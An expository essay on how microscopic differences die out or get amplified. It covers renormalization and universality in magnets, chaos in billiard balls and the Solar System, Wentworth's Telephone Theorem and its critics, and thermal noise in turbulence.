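# Systems in which microscopic differences decide large-scale outcomes

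## When microscopic detail can be ignored: the example of a magnet

Most things large enough to see have far more parts than anyone could follow, yet a few numbers are often enough to predict what they will do. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a boiler from the temperature, the volume and the amount of steam. The positions of the 10^25 or so individual molecules make no difference that a gauge could register. In other systems, small differences can decide the outcome. Two raindrops that land a centimetre apart on a mountain ridge can end up in different oceans, and predicting which drop goes where requires a description fine enough to distinguish their landing points.

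The question of when small differences die out and when they decide the outcome comes up in physics, meteorology and evolutionary biology. It also comes up for optimizers, which are processes that select from many options the ones that score highest on some target. The theory of magnets is physicists' most exact account of a system in which small differences die out.

Microscopic detail means any feature of a system too fine to appear in the large-scale description in use. It need not be physically small. One household's bankruptcy is microscopic detail to an economist who works with national income. Amplification occurs when a small difference between two otherwise identical systems grows into a large difference in outcome. An effective theory predicts behaviour at one scale from a few variables and leaves out finer detail.

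Leaving detail out is legitimate under a condition that one can write down. Let M stand for the large-scale variables now, m for the complete microscopic state, and F for some large-scale fact about the future. The effective theory works when

P(F | M, m) ≈ P(F | M),

which means that someone who already knows M learns almost nothing more about F from being told m. The condition covers large-scale facts only. Anyone who asks where one particular molecule will be in a second gets no help from M. Nor does the condition make the microscopic world idle, since the boiling point of a liquid comes from the forces between its molecules. The engineer simply looks the boiling point up, and one measured number then stands in for all of those forces.

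The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1908), in *Chance*, gave an example from outside physics. The manager of a life insurance company can pay dividends without knowing when any customer will die, because the average over many customers is steady. If a doctor told him, after the customers had signed, how long each of them would live, he would know much more but the dividends would be the same.

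### A magnet near its critical temperature

Heat a bar of iron to about 770 °C and it stops being a magnet. The temperature at which this happens is the critical temperature, T_c. The simplest case to analyse is a uniaxial magnet, in which the magnetic moment of each atom (its spin) points either up or down along a single axis. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, start from the standard description of such a magnet, the Ising model. Spins sᵢ, each +1 or −1, sit on a regular lattice, and an arrangement of spins has the energy

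E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − H Σ sᵢ.

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours, and with J positive the energy is lower when neighbours agree. H is an external magnetic field. In thermal equilibrium each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy. At high temperature this factor is nearly the same for every arrangement, so up and down spins cancel. At low temperature the bar is almost certain to be in an arrangement where most spins agree, which gives it a net magnetization.

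Let t = (T − T_c)/T_c be the temperature offset. As t approaches zero, patches of agreeing spins appear in all sizes up to a largest typical size, the correlation length ξ, which grows as |t|^−ν. Just below T_c, the magnetization grows as |t|^β. The powers ν and β, called critical exponents, are pure numbers, and one might expect them to depend on the crystal.

They don't, and they don't even depend on its being a crystal. When water boils, its density drops abruptly as the liquid turns to vapour. At higher pressure the drop is smaller, and at one particular pressure and temperature, the critical point, it vanishes. Thomas Andrews found such a point in carbon dioxide in the nineteenth century. Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers (1977) relate in *Critical‐point universality and fluids* that in 1895 Pierre Curie measured nickel and was struck by how much its magnetization curves looked like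 the density curves of carbon dioxide near that point.

A crude model partly explains the likeness between fluids and magnets. It divides the space that a fluid occupies into cells, each with the value +1 if it holds a molecule and −1 if it is empty, and neighbouring molecules attract each other. The energy is then that of the Ising model, with density in the role of magnetization and the chemical potential (in practice, the pressure) in the role of the magnetic field. But a real fluid has no cells, and its molecules have shapes and move about, so the model alone is no reason to expect a real fluid and a real magnet to share exponents to the second or third digit.

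Measurements suggest that they do. The experimental values collected by Rychkov (2020), in *3D Ising Model*, are listed below with the most precise computed values, from Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. The exponent η describes how fast correlations fall off with distance at the critical point. A binary fluid is a pair of liquids that mix on one side of a critical temperature and separate on the other. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, but relabelling every second spin gives the same mathematics as for a ferromagnet.

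| System | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Computed, three-dimensional Ising | 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 | 0.036297612 ± 0.000000048 |
| Binary fluid (1989) | 0.628 ± 0.008 | 0.0300 ± 0.0015 |
| Binary fluid (2009) | 0.629 ± 0.003 | 0.032 ± 0.013 |
| Binary mixture (1994) | 0.623 ± 0.013 | 0.039 ± 0.004 |
| Liquid and vapour (2000 for ν, 1998 for η) | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.042 ± 0.006 |
| Uniaxial antiferromagnet (1987) | 0.64 ± 0.01 | not given |

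An older theory due to Lev Landau, which ignores fluctuations, puts ν at exactly 0.5 for all of these systems. The data rule that out and fit the Ising value, but only to about one per cent, and Rychkov calls the experimental accuracy "not amazing". Some entries fit badly, such as the 1989 value of η, which is about four of its own error bars below the computed one. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two liquid–vapour measurements of β, 0.324 ± 0.002 and 0.341 ± 0.002, which cannot both be right as quoted. The computed exponents imply 0.326. The experiments therefore support a shared set of exponents, but the case for exact equality depends on theory.

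Further evidence comes from a 1977 article in Physics Today, in which Levelt Sengers and her co-authors rescaled data for helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water, using constants specific to each fluid. When plotted on the same axes, the data for all five fluids fell on one curve.

### Coarse-graining

The explanation comes from looking at the same magnet at coarser and coarser resolution, a process called coarse-graining. Leo Kadanoff supplied the general idea, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into a theory called the renormalization group.

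1. Cut the lattice into cubes with three spins on a side, so that each cube holds 27 spins.
2. Replace each cube by a single block spin, which is up if most of the 27 are up and down otherwise.
3. Find the energy function for the block spins. Take one arrangement of blocks, add up the probabilities of all the fine arrangements that produce it, and do the same for every other arrangement of blocks. The logarithm of each total, with its sign reversed, takes the place of E/T.
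4. Shrink all lengths by a factor of three, so that the blocks sit as close together as the spins did.
5. Start again, with blocks in place of spins.

The third step discards microscopic detail. Of the roughly 134 million arrangements of 27 spins, half give an up block and half a down block, and the sum keeps only the combined probability of each half. The new energy function is usually more complicated than the old one because, besides the coupling between neighbouring blocks, it has weak couplings between blocks further apart, among groups of four blocks, and so on. A magnet can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for every possible coupling, and the five steps as a rule that moves the point.

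Each round divides the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, by three. Away from T_c that length is finite, so after enough rounds it shrinks to about one spacing, and the system is then simply ordered or disordered. Exactly at T_c the length is infinite and stays infinite after each round, so the point moves among critical systems until it reaches a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. Magnets with different crystal structures start at different points and reach the same fixed point.

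Nobody can do the third step exactly in three dimensions, and Rychkov notes that the renormalization group still lacks a full mathematical justification. Physicists approximate the step and check the results by simulation. The precise numbers in the table come from a separate method, the conformal bootstrap. It assumes that the correlations at a critical point have certain symmetries, then rules out every set of exponents that would make those correlations inconsistent with one another. Nobody has proved that the real magnet satisfies these assumptions either. Still, these very different methods agree closely on the exponents, which is reassuring.

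### What grows and what shrinks

Near the fixed point, each round multiplies a small deviation by a constant factor. Call the factor λ(b) for blocks of side b. Two rounds with b = 3 do the same job as one round with b = 9, so λ(9) = λ(3)². The smooth functions that behave like this for every b are powers:

λ(b) = b^y.

The number y is the parameter's scaling exponent. Physicists call a parameter relevant if y is positive, which means its influence grows at larger scales, and irrelevant if y is negative, which means its influence fades. A parameter that is irrelevant in this technical sense may still be large, and may matter a good deal to a chemist.

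For the three-dimensional Ising fixed point, y = 3 − Δ, where the scaling dimension Δ measures how fast correlations in the corresponding quantity fall with distance. Chang and colleagues computed Δ = 1.41262528 for the quantity that corresponds to temperature, which gives y ≈ 1.59 for the temperature offset, and Δ = 0.518148806 for the quantity that corresponds to the magnetic field, which gives y ≈ 2.48 for the field. Rychkov's figure for the leading irrelevant parameter, the one that fades most slowly, gives y ≈ −0.83.

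Now view the magnet at a scale 1,000 times coarser. Ten doublings nearly do it. Each doubling multiplies the temperature offset by 3.0 and the leading irrelevant parameter by 0.56, and these factors compound:

- temperature offset: 1,000^1.587 ≈ 58,000
- magnetic field: 1,000^2.482 ≈ 28 million
- leading irrelevant parameter: 1,000^−0.830 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3 per cent of what it was

The wavelength of visible light is about 1,000 times the distance between neighbouring molecules in a fluid. Carbon dioxide has its critical point near 304 kelvin, and one part in 58,000 of that is five thousandths of a degree. An offset that small from the critical temperature is negligible at the scale of molecules but grows to order one at the scale of light waves. This is also why a fluid very near its critical point turns milky, as its density varies in patches big enough to scatter light.

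The offset |t| reaches order one when b^1.587 × |t| = 1, and the value of b at which this happens is the correlation length ξ in lattice spacings. So ξ = |t|^(−1/1.587), which gives the exponent ν = 1/1.587 = 0.630. This result depends on the particular magnet only through the fixed point it flows to.

Suppose an experimenter swaps one magnet for another with a different lattice, or with an extra interaction between next-nearest neighbours. The swap changes many couplings at once. Most of the change lies along irrelevant directions and fades. The part along the temperature direction does not fade, and it shifts the critical temperature T_c. When the experimenter measures temperatures relative to the new T_c, the exponents are the same as before. The same is true when a fluid replaces the magnet. Systems with different microscopic make-up can thus share the same large-scale behaviour, which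 is called universality. Systems that share a fixed point form a universality class.

Rychkov counts the relevant parameters by counting the quantities that must be tuned to reach the critical point. A fluid has two, because only its pressure and temperature must be tuned. A third relevant parameter would grow and push the fluid away from the fixed point unless it was tuned as well.

Some microscopic facts still matter after coarse-graining, and most of them are yes-or-no facts. Pelissetto and Vicari name two for the Ising class: the ordering quantity is a single number, and the interactions are effectively short-ranged. If the spins can point in any direction, the magnet belongs to another class and its exponents change. The number of dimensions also matters. In a flat layer β is 1/8, while in bulk it is 0.326. According to *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017), the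 theory's great strength is that anyone who can tell which class a material belongs to can predict its exponents, even if the material fits the model only roughly.

Irrelevant parameters still have some effect at any finite distance from T_c. The leading corrections to the power laws shrink roughly as |t|^0.52, where the exponent is 0.83 times ν. One per cent away from T_c, this factor is still about 0.09, and at one part in ten thousand it is below 0.01. Such corrections may account for some of the disagreements among experiments, though nothing above shows that they do. Some irrelevant parameters can't be set to zero, because certain quantities diverge as the parameter approaches zero. Physicists call such a parameter dangerously irrelevant, and the standard example is found in the Ising magnet in more than four dimensions.

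Effective theories can describe systems that amplify small differences. In the magnet, a temperature offset grows 58,000-fold as the length scale increases 1,000-fold, and the sign of that offset decides whether the bar is magnetic. The magnet is still predictable because only two parameters grow, and a thermometer and a field probe can measure both.

Even in a magnet, microscopic detail can't always be ignored. When a uniaxial magnet is cooled through its critical temperature, T_c, in as little field as the laboratory can manage, the theory predicts how strong the magnetization will be but not whether it will point up or down. The direction depends on some stray field or chance imbalance, which may be too weak for any instrument to detect. In that case, the best available forecast is even odds.

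This growth occurs with increasing scale in a system at rest, whereas errors in a system of colliding balls grow over time and can multiply at every collision. It is harder to tell whether an optimizer's goal content, meaning what its target assigns to each outcome, acts like a relevant parameter, because nobody has a ready-made fixed point to compute from.

### Maxwell and Poincaré on small causes

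The contrast between the boiler and the raindrops is much older than the theory of the magnet. In *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, which he read in Cambridge on 11 February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small change later, and unstable when such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. He argued that the maxim that like causes have like effects holds only for stable systems. His example of stability was the larger motions of the Solar System.

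His examples of instability include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. He saw that in such cases the system holds energy that stays locked up until the system reaches a certain configuration, and that the work needed to get it there bears no fixed proportion to the energy released. One can look for this mechanism in a system. He also thought that the unstable points in a life or a process are separated by long predictable stretches, and that they become more common as systems become more complex.

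Poincaré discussed very small causes with large effects in his work on chance. In one of his examples, a cone balanced on its tip falls, and a slight breath of air decides which way. In another, a player spins a needle over a dial with a hundred alternating red and black sections. Changing the push by one part in a thousand moves the needle from red to black, and no hand can control a push that finely. The odds are still even, whatever the player's habits, as long as the probability of a push varies smoothly with its strength. Each narrow band of pushes that ends on red then has a neighbour, almost equally likely, that ends on black. The sensitivity that makes a single spin unpredictable therefore also makes the average over many spins predictable.

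Poincaré used that argument to define a difference as small if the probability stays practically constant across it. This definition does not depend on what people can see.

His best-known example is the birth of Napoleon. He wrote that deflecting one sperm cell by a hundredth of an inch would have prevented Napoleon's birth and changed the fate of a continent. That distance is tiny compared with a continent, though it is about five times the length of the cell. The difference doesn't average out as it does at the dial, because Europe had only one such history, not ten thousand.

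Between them the two essays hold most of what one needs to ask about any system in which a small difference seems to decide a large outcome:

- **What differs?** In the magnet it is a temperature or a field; for Napoleon it was the path of a cell.
- **How small is the difference, and by what measure?** It may be small against the outcome, against the accuracy of instruments, or against the natural spread of the quantity itself, and these can give opposite answers.
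- **What amplifies it?** Candidates include stored energy, repeated collisions, copying, and a search that keeps only the highest scorer.
- **Is the result random or systematic?** Tiny variations in the push leave red and black equally likely. A dial with slightly wider red sections favours red on every spin, and there the error grows with the number of spins instead of averaging out.

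## Colliding balls and planets: growing errors and conserved quantities

Collisions are the easiest amplifier to analyse because simple geometry shows how much an error grows. In a row of identical billiard balls on a frictionless table, each ball has radius R and neighbouring centres are a distance L apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row with a small angular error Δθ, in radians.

1. The first ball's path misses the centre of the second ball by about LΔθ.
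2. The balls touch when their centres are one diameter, 2R, apart. At that moment the line joining the centres makes an angle of about LΔθ/2R with the first ball's path.
3. Smooth balls push each other along that line, so the second ball leaves along it, with an angular error of about (L/2R)Δθ.
4. The second ball rolls on to the third, and the same thing happens.

After n collisions the error is about (L/2R)ⁿΔθ. When the angle is measured from the row of balls, the exact factor per collision is L/2R − 1. This is close to L/2R when the balls are far apart, but if the gaps are narrower than a ball's diameter, the factor is below 1 and the error shrinks with each collision.

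Suppose each collision multiplies the error by 10 and the player's aim is off by a billionth of a radian. A ball rolled from London to New York with that error would arrive about 6 millimetres off target. In the row, the error after eight collisions is a tenth of a radian, or nearly six degrees, and the moving ball misses or barely grazes the next one. A player whose aim is a thousand times better gets three more collisions. Errors grow even faster when balls meet at random angles.

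### The Lyapunov exponent and the predictability horizon

Let two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. If the distance between them grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt),

then λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. Strictly, λ is the long-run average of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for a starting difference so small that it never reaches the size of the system. In the row of balls λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per collision. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7.

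Chaos means deterministic dynamics in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, on average, until they are as large as the system allows. Exponential error growth alone does not make a system chaotic. If a biologist miscounts 1,000 cells by 1 per cent and the cells double every hour, a forecast based on that count will be wrong by 10,240 cells after ten hours. That error is still only 1 per cent of the population, so the forecast is proportionally as accurate as the original count.

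The predictability horizon is the time after which a forecast of the exact state is no better than a typical state drawn at random. If Δ is the size of the differences between typical states, the horizon is

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The precision of the measurement, δ₀, sits inside a logarithm. Each tenfold improvement therefore adds the same fixed amount of time, however good the instruments already are. (The formula assumes that λ is the same for errors of every size, which fails in turbulent air.)

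### The future of the planets

Planets rarely collide, but their constant pull on one another also amplifies errors. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated how the planets' orbits slowly change shape over 200 million years, and found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets, Mercury to Mars. An error of 15 metres in Earth's position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years (Laskar 2012, *Is the Solar System stable?*).

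Cutting the initial error to 15 millimetres would add only 30 million years. At the same rate of growth, a forecast of Earth's position 5 billion years ahead, near the end of the Sun's life, would need a starting error of about 10^−489 metres, far smaller than a proton, which is about 10^−15 metres across. Laskar (2008) put the practical limit for a precise solution at about 40 million years.

Astronomers therefore run many simulations from slightly different starting points and count the outcomes. In August 2008 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau started 2,501 simulations, each covering the next 5 billion years. The starting size of Mercury's orbit differed by 0.38 millimetres between neighbouring runs and by less than a metre across the whole set, well within the measurement uncertainty. In about 99 per cent of the runs, the planets kept orbiting much as they do now.

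In the remaining runs Mercury's eccentricity rose steeply. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a very thin ellipse. Mercury's is about 0.2 today, and it has to exceed 0.7 before Mercury can hit Venus. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) gives the fates of 21 such runs:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Mercury hit the Sun | 9 |
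| Mercury hit Venus | 6 |
| No collision within 5 billion years, but very close encounters | 5 |
| Mars passed within 794 km of Earth's surface, then hit the Sun | 1 |

Laskar and Gastineau followed up the Mars case with 201 more runs, started close to the moment when the inner planets fell into disorder, about 3.34 billion years from now. According to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from their institute at Paris Observatory, Mars hit Earth in 29 runs, Venus did in 18 and Mercury in one. Mars left the Solar System in five. The rest ended in other collisions within 100 million years. These counts apply only once the disorder has begun, so they are not Earth's present odds of a collision.

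In an earlier experiment, in 1994, Laskar searched for small shifts in position that would make Mercury's orbit highly elongated. He simulated 500 million years, made four copies with positions shifted by 15 metres, ran all five onward, kept the one in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated, and repeated the procedure from there. Thirteen steps raised Mercury's eccentricity above 0.9 in less than 3.5 billion years, with shifts totalling less than 200 metres. Without this selection, shifts of this kind lead to such an orbit in about one run in a hundred. Laskar found no collisions when he tried the same search on Venus, Earth and Mars. His averaged equations lose accuracy close to a collision, which was one reason for the full simulations of 2008.

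A small shift in Mercury's starting position changes which runs go wrong but hardly changes how many do. A small change in the law of gravity can change the number, because it affects every run in the same direction. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and general relativity speeds up the turning from 5.15 to 5.58 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Jupiter's corresponding rate is 4.25. When the two rates come close together, Jupiter's pulls accumulate and stretch Mercury's orbit. Relativity keeps the rates further apart. Laskar reports that the chance of a collision within 5 billion years rises from about 1 per cent to 60 per cent when simulations leave out relativity.

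### Revised odds

Later simulations have largely confirmed the odds for Mercury but not the earlier results for Earth. Zeebe (2015), in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, ran 1,600 simulations, shifting Mercury's starting distance by 1.75 millimetres from one run to the next. Mercury's eccentricity passed 0.8 in ten of them, and all ten ended with Mercury hitting Venus or the Sun. That is 0.6 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in 2009, a difference too small to be significant with samples of this size.

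None of Zeebe's runs endangered Earth. That alone is weak evidence that Earth is safe, since a disaster that occurred once in 2,501 runs would be absent from 1,600 runs about half the time. Stronger evidence comes from his finding that the standard algorithm, which Laskar and Gastineau had used throughout, gave false results once Mercury's orbit was very elongated and the planet began passing close to Venus. When Zeebe switched to a more careful algorithm at that point, Mercury typically survived longer before colliding.

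*Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) added two sets of 2,750 runs to the two older sets, for 9,601 runs in all. The chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable is about 1 in 1,000 by 3 billion years from now and 1 in 100 by 5 billion. The sets agreed even though some included the Moon, Pluto and tides and others left them out. These details can change the outcome of a single run without noticeably changing the odds. An earlier set by some of the same researchers did give significantly higher odds late in the period, probably because its time step was too long. *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (Abbot, Webber and colleagues, 2021) estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 over the next 2 billion years.

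All these simulations treat the Solar System as isolated. In such a model, a passing star counts as microscopic detail despite its size. In *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, Kaib and Raymond (2025) add passing stars to the simulations. About 19 stars pass within a parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years. Nearly all of them have almost no effect on the planets, and the overall effect depends mainly on the strongest encounter.

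In their first thousand simulations with passing stars, five lost a planet, compared with one in the comparison set, too few to conclude much. So they simulated one of the strongest encounters, a kind with a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next 5 billion years, in each of 2,000 runs. At least one planet was lost in 225 of these runs. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.56 per cent chance that a star destabilizes the planets, on top of the 0.8 to 1 per cent chance from their own dynamics. About half of the unstable runs lost more than one planet. The chance that Earth collides with another planet or leaves the Solar System was about 0.2 per cent, so Zeebe's conclusion that Earth is highly stable holds only if passing stars are ignored.

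Much of the danger comes from Uranus and Neptune. Neptune's year is now 1.96 times as long as Uranus's. About 4 per cent of runs became unstable when a star lowered that ratio to 1.92, compared with 58 per cent when a star raised it by the same amount, to exactly 2. The difference arises because, at a ratio of 2, the planets' pulls on each other repeat at the same points in their orbits.

### What chaos does not scramble

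If the billiard balls collide in a closed box for a long time, still without friction, nobody can say where any particular ball will be, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay exactly the same. An observer who misjudged the energy by 1 per cent at the start is still wrong by 1 per cent after a trillion collisions.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that most of the summaries people use arise this way. If each collision multiplies an error by ten, the unknown digits move one place to the left each time, so after twelve collisions the result depends on the twelfth decimal place of the original aim, which no instrument has measured. The information in the measured digits still exists, because the motion is reversible, but it is now spread over relationships among many digits of many balls. Similarly, someone who learns only that two hidden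 coins landed the same way gains one bit of information about the pair but none about either coin.

This mixing leaves the energy unchanged because the dynamics conserve it. The best long-range forecast is then the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the known energy, volume and number of balls. For a gas, these three quantities carry the same information as temperature, pressure and volume, which are roughly what the engineer reads off the boiler. On this account, chaos makes almost everything else one could measure useless for long-range forecasts, leaving only a short list of useful quantities. Wentworth adds that chaos alone does not guarantee a short list. A gas has something like 10^24 variables, and a summary that left out only ten million of them would still be too long to use. How short the list is in practice has to be determined by observation.

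Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a forecaster who must predict the velocity of molecule number 57 in a gas a long time from now. Learning physics improves the forecast until it matches the standard distribution of velocities for a gas with the given energy per molecule. After that, more intelligence or better instruments make no difference until the forecaster can simulate the entire gas exactly.

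In a later essay Wentworth argued that sensitivity of this kind is the normal case, even outside physics. Suppose a function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and an independent coin flip sets the output for each possible input. A forecaster who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits, or 99.995 per cent of them, is still left with 2^50 possible inputs, about 10^15. Almost exactly half of these give an output of 1. The forecaster's typical edge over even odds is therefore about 1.5 parts in 100 million, so the known bits provide only about 6 × 10^−16 bits of information about the output.

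In a majority vote over the same million bits, by contrast, the known bits determine the result about 96 per cent of the time if the bits are random. Wentworth mentions weighted votes among the least sensitive functions and concludes that someone should characterize insensitive functions in general, which he had not done. The count of random functions shows that insensitivity is rare among all possible functions, but not that it is rare among the functions people care about. Physical laws are not random draws, and averages behave much more like votes than like random functions.

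### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth has also tried to prove that only conserved quantities carry information over long distances. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. The original message is M₀, and each later version (M₁, M₂ and so on) depends only on the one before. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

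1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never increase as n grows, because each player works only from the previous whisper.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each further step loses almost nothing.
4. If a step loses exactly nothing, then there are functions f and g such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with certainty, and everything Mₙ reveals about M₀ is contained in f(Mₙ).

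The last step has a short proof. Let f(Mₙ) be the probability distribution for M₀ given Mₙ, and let g(Mₙ₊₁) be the distribution for M₀ given Mₙ₊₁. If the whisper from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ lost no information about M₀, the two distributions must be the same. In the party game, the length of the message might survive while its content is lost. In a box of gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and energy is one of the quantities that survive.

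Information can also survive when no single step is perfect, provided that there are enough copies. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, each with an independent random error of variance σ², and throws the original away. They cut two copies of each of those, and so on. The average length in the first generation has an error of variance σ²/2. The second generation adds σ²/4, the third σ²/8, and the total never exceeds σ². After any number of generations the average is still as good as one direct measurement of the original string. (Living things preserve their genes by copying too.)

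A commenter on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological". The commenter read the theorem as meaning that the distribution for M₀ given the latest message is all one needs to guess M₀, and that this distribution eventually stops changing. The commenter had no idea how to find quantities such as temperature or pressure from it in a general system, and also pointed out that the proof covers the case where the loss stops completely, not the case where it only becomes slower and slower.

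Soares published a harsher assessment in 2023, after long discussions with Wentworth. He objected that the theorem applies only to an infinite chain of variables, and that its result there is not the limit of anything informative about long finite chains. This matters because Wentworth hopes to explain everyday concepts such as trees and windows in this way (his natural abstraction hypothesis), and the world contains only finitely many of them. Soares also thought that Wentworth's claims in plain English went well beyond what he had proved. He shared the underlying hope, though, and thought that somebody could probably repair the theorem. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

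The objection hardly affects the gas example, since nobody needs the theorem to know that energy is conserved. It matters more for systems where the useful quantities are only nearly conserved, such as the Solar System. With a Lyapunov time of 5 million years, errors in the inner planets' orbits could grow by a factor of e a thousand times in 5 billion years, yet in 99 runs out of 100 nothing dramatic happens. A system with many variables has a set of Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which two copies can differ, and the 5 million years comes from the largest. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) reports that the exponents span a factor of about 100. The smallest are linked to certain combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts that the strongest resonances leave unchanged and only weak ones disturb. These combinations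 drift so slowly that they appear to hold the orbits in place for most of the Sun's life.

In a theorem about the infinite limit, such quantities count as lost, but over 5 billion years they are among the most useful things to know. Geologists already rely on something similar when they date ancient climates by a 405,000-year cycle in the eccentricity of Earth's orbit. Laskar considers this cycle usable well beyond the 40 million years covered by a precise solution. Abbot (2024), in *AI can identify Solar System instability billions of years in advance*, trained a classifier on simulated histories of the planets to recognize those in which Mercury's orbit becomes unstable. The classifier remained effective up to 3.5 billion years before the instability, about 35 times as far ahead as anyone can predict Mercury's position.

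## Weather and turbulence: how far small disturbances spread

In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted another look at some weather his computer had simulated. He restarted the program from halfway through, typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The computer worked with six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so he entered 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month the two runs stopped resembling each other. At that rate, an error of 0.000127 grows to about 0.5 in about 48 days.

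In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz found the same behaviour in just three equations for a fluid heated from below, and these became the standard example of chaos. In such a system, each extra correct decimal place in the starting values extends the forecast by the same amount, about 13 days if errors double every four days. In 1969 Lorenz argued that atmospheric forecasts may have a time limit that extra decimal places cannot extend.

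### Why the horizon can stay finite

Turbulent air is full of swirls, or eddies, of many sizes. An error in the small eddies soon disturbs eddies twice as large, which disturb eddies twice as large again, and so on. How long this error cascade takes depends on how fast the eddies turn.

1. In fully developed turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to small ones at a steady rate ε per kilogram of air. The typical speed of an eddy of size ℓ is then about (εℓ)^(1/3).
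2. The eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, or ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), which is about 0.63.
3. Suppose that an error needs about one turnover time to spread from eddies of half a given size to eddies of that size. If the largest eddy turns over in a time τ, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches it after

τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7τ.

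The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. Eddies less than a thousandth the size of the largest together contribute only about 1 per cent of that total, so a forecaster who measured every one of them perfectly would gain almost nothing. Smaller errors grow faster here, whereas in the row of billiard balls the Lyapunov exponent was the same for errors of every size.

The total time is finite only because small eddies turn over faster. If speed were directly proportional to size, every eddy would take equally long to turn, each step of the cascade would add the same amount of time, and better measurements would always extend the forecast. Aircraft measurements suggest that wind speed varies roughly as the one-third power of eddy size up to a few hundred kilometres, and is closer to directly proportional above that. The argument for a finite horizon is therefore stronger for a thunderstorm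 than for a continent-sized weather system.

### Thermal noise in a model of turbulence

The random motion of molecules disturbs even perfectly still air, and nobody can remove it. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this thermal noise could make large eddies unpredictable by itself. They used values typical of the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of the atmosphere, with eddies up to 1 km across, speeds of 3.42 m/s and an energy dissipation rate ε of 0.04 m²/s³. When the equations of fluid motion are scaled to these values, the strength of the thermal noise, Θ, is about 2.59 × 10^−39. The equations use its square root, about 5 × 10^−20, which still seems small enough to leave out.

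No computer can check this directly. The Reynolds number, Re, measures how weak viscosity is compared with the flow's own momentum. In the boundary layer it is about 230 million, whereas full simulations of nearly incompressible flow with thermal noise have reached only about 500. Bandak and colleagues therefore used a shell model, which keeps a single complex number uₙ for all the eddies of one size. Each size ℓₙ is half the one before, so 40 shells cover a range of about a trillion. The equation for each shell is

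duₙ/dt = (exchange with nearby shells) − kₙ²uₙ/Re + √Θ kₙξₙ + Ffₙ,

where kₙ = 1/ℓₙ. The second term is viscosity, the third is thermal noise (ξₙ is random) and the last is the stirring that keeps the largest eddies going. A shell exchanges energy only with shells up to two steps away, so an error has to climb through the sizes in order.

They ran the model many times from exactly the same starting state, changing only the random noise. At first the noise pushed the runs apart slowly, in every shell. Then the smallest eddies became chaotic and the differences there grew exponentially. When those differences could grow no further, the disorder advanced to larger and larger eddies. It randomized eddies of size ℓ, in the sense that the variance between runs reached the average energy at that size, after a time

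t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

For the boundary-layer value of ε, this is 9.9 seconds times ℓ^(2/3), with ℓ in metres:

| Eddy size | Time until randomized |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.1 seconds |
| 1 m | 9.9 seconds |
| 10 m | 46 seconds |
| 100 m | 3.6 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes (about 1,000 seconds) |

A kilometre-wide eddy turns over in a little under five minutes, so molecular motion randomizes it within three or four turnovers.

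The formula, which holds above about 10 cm, does not include the strength of the noise. That strength matters only during the exponential stage, where the time the disturbance takes to grow depends, as usual, on the logarithm of the noise strength. The smallest eddies turn over in about 0.02 seconds. By Bandak and colleagues' rough estimate, noise a thousand times weaker would delay the disturbance's growth by about seven of those turnovers, or less than a fifth of a second.

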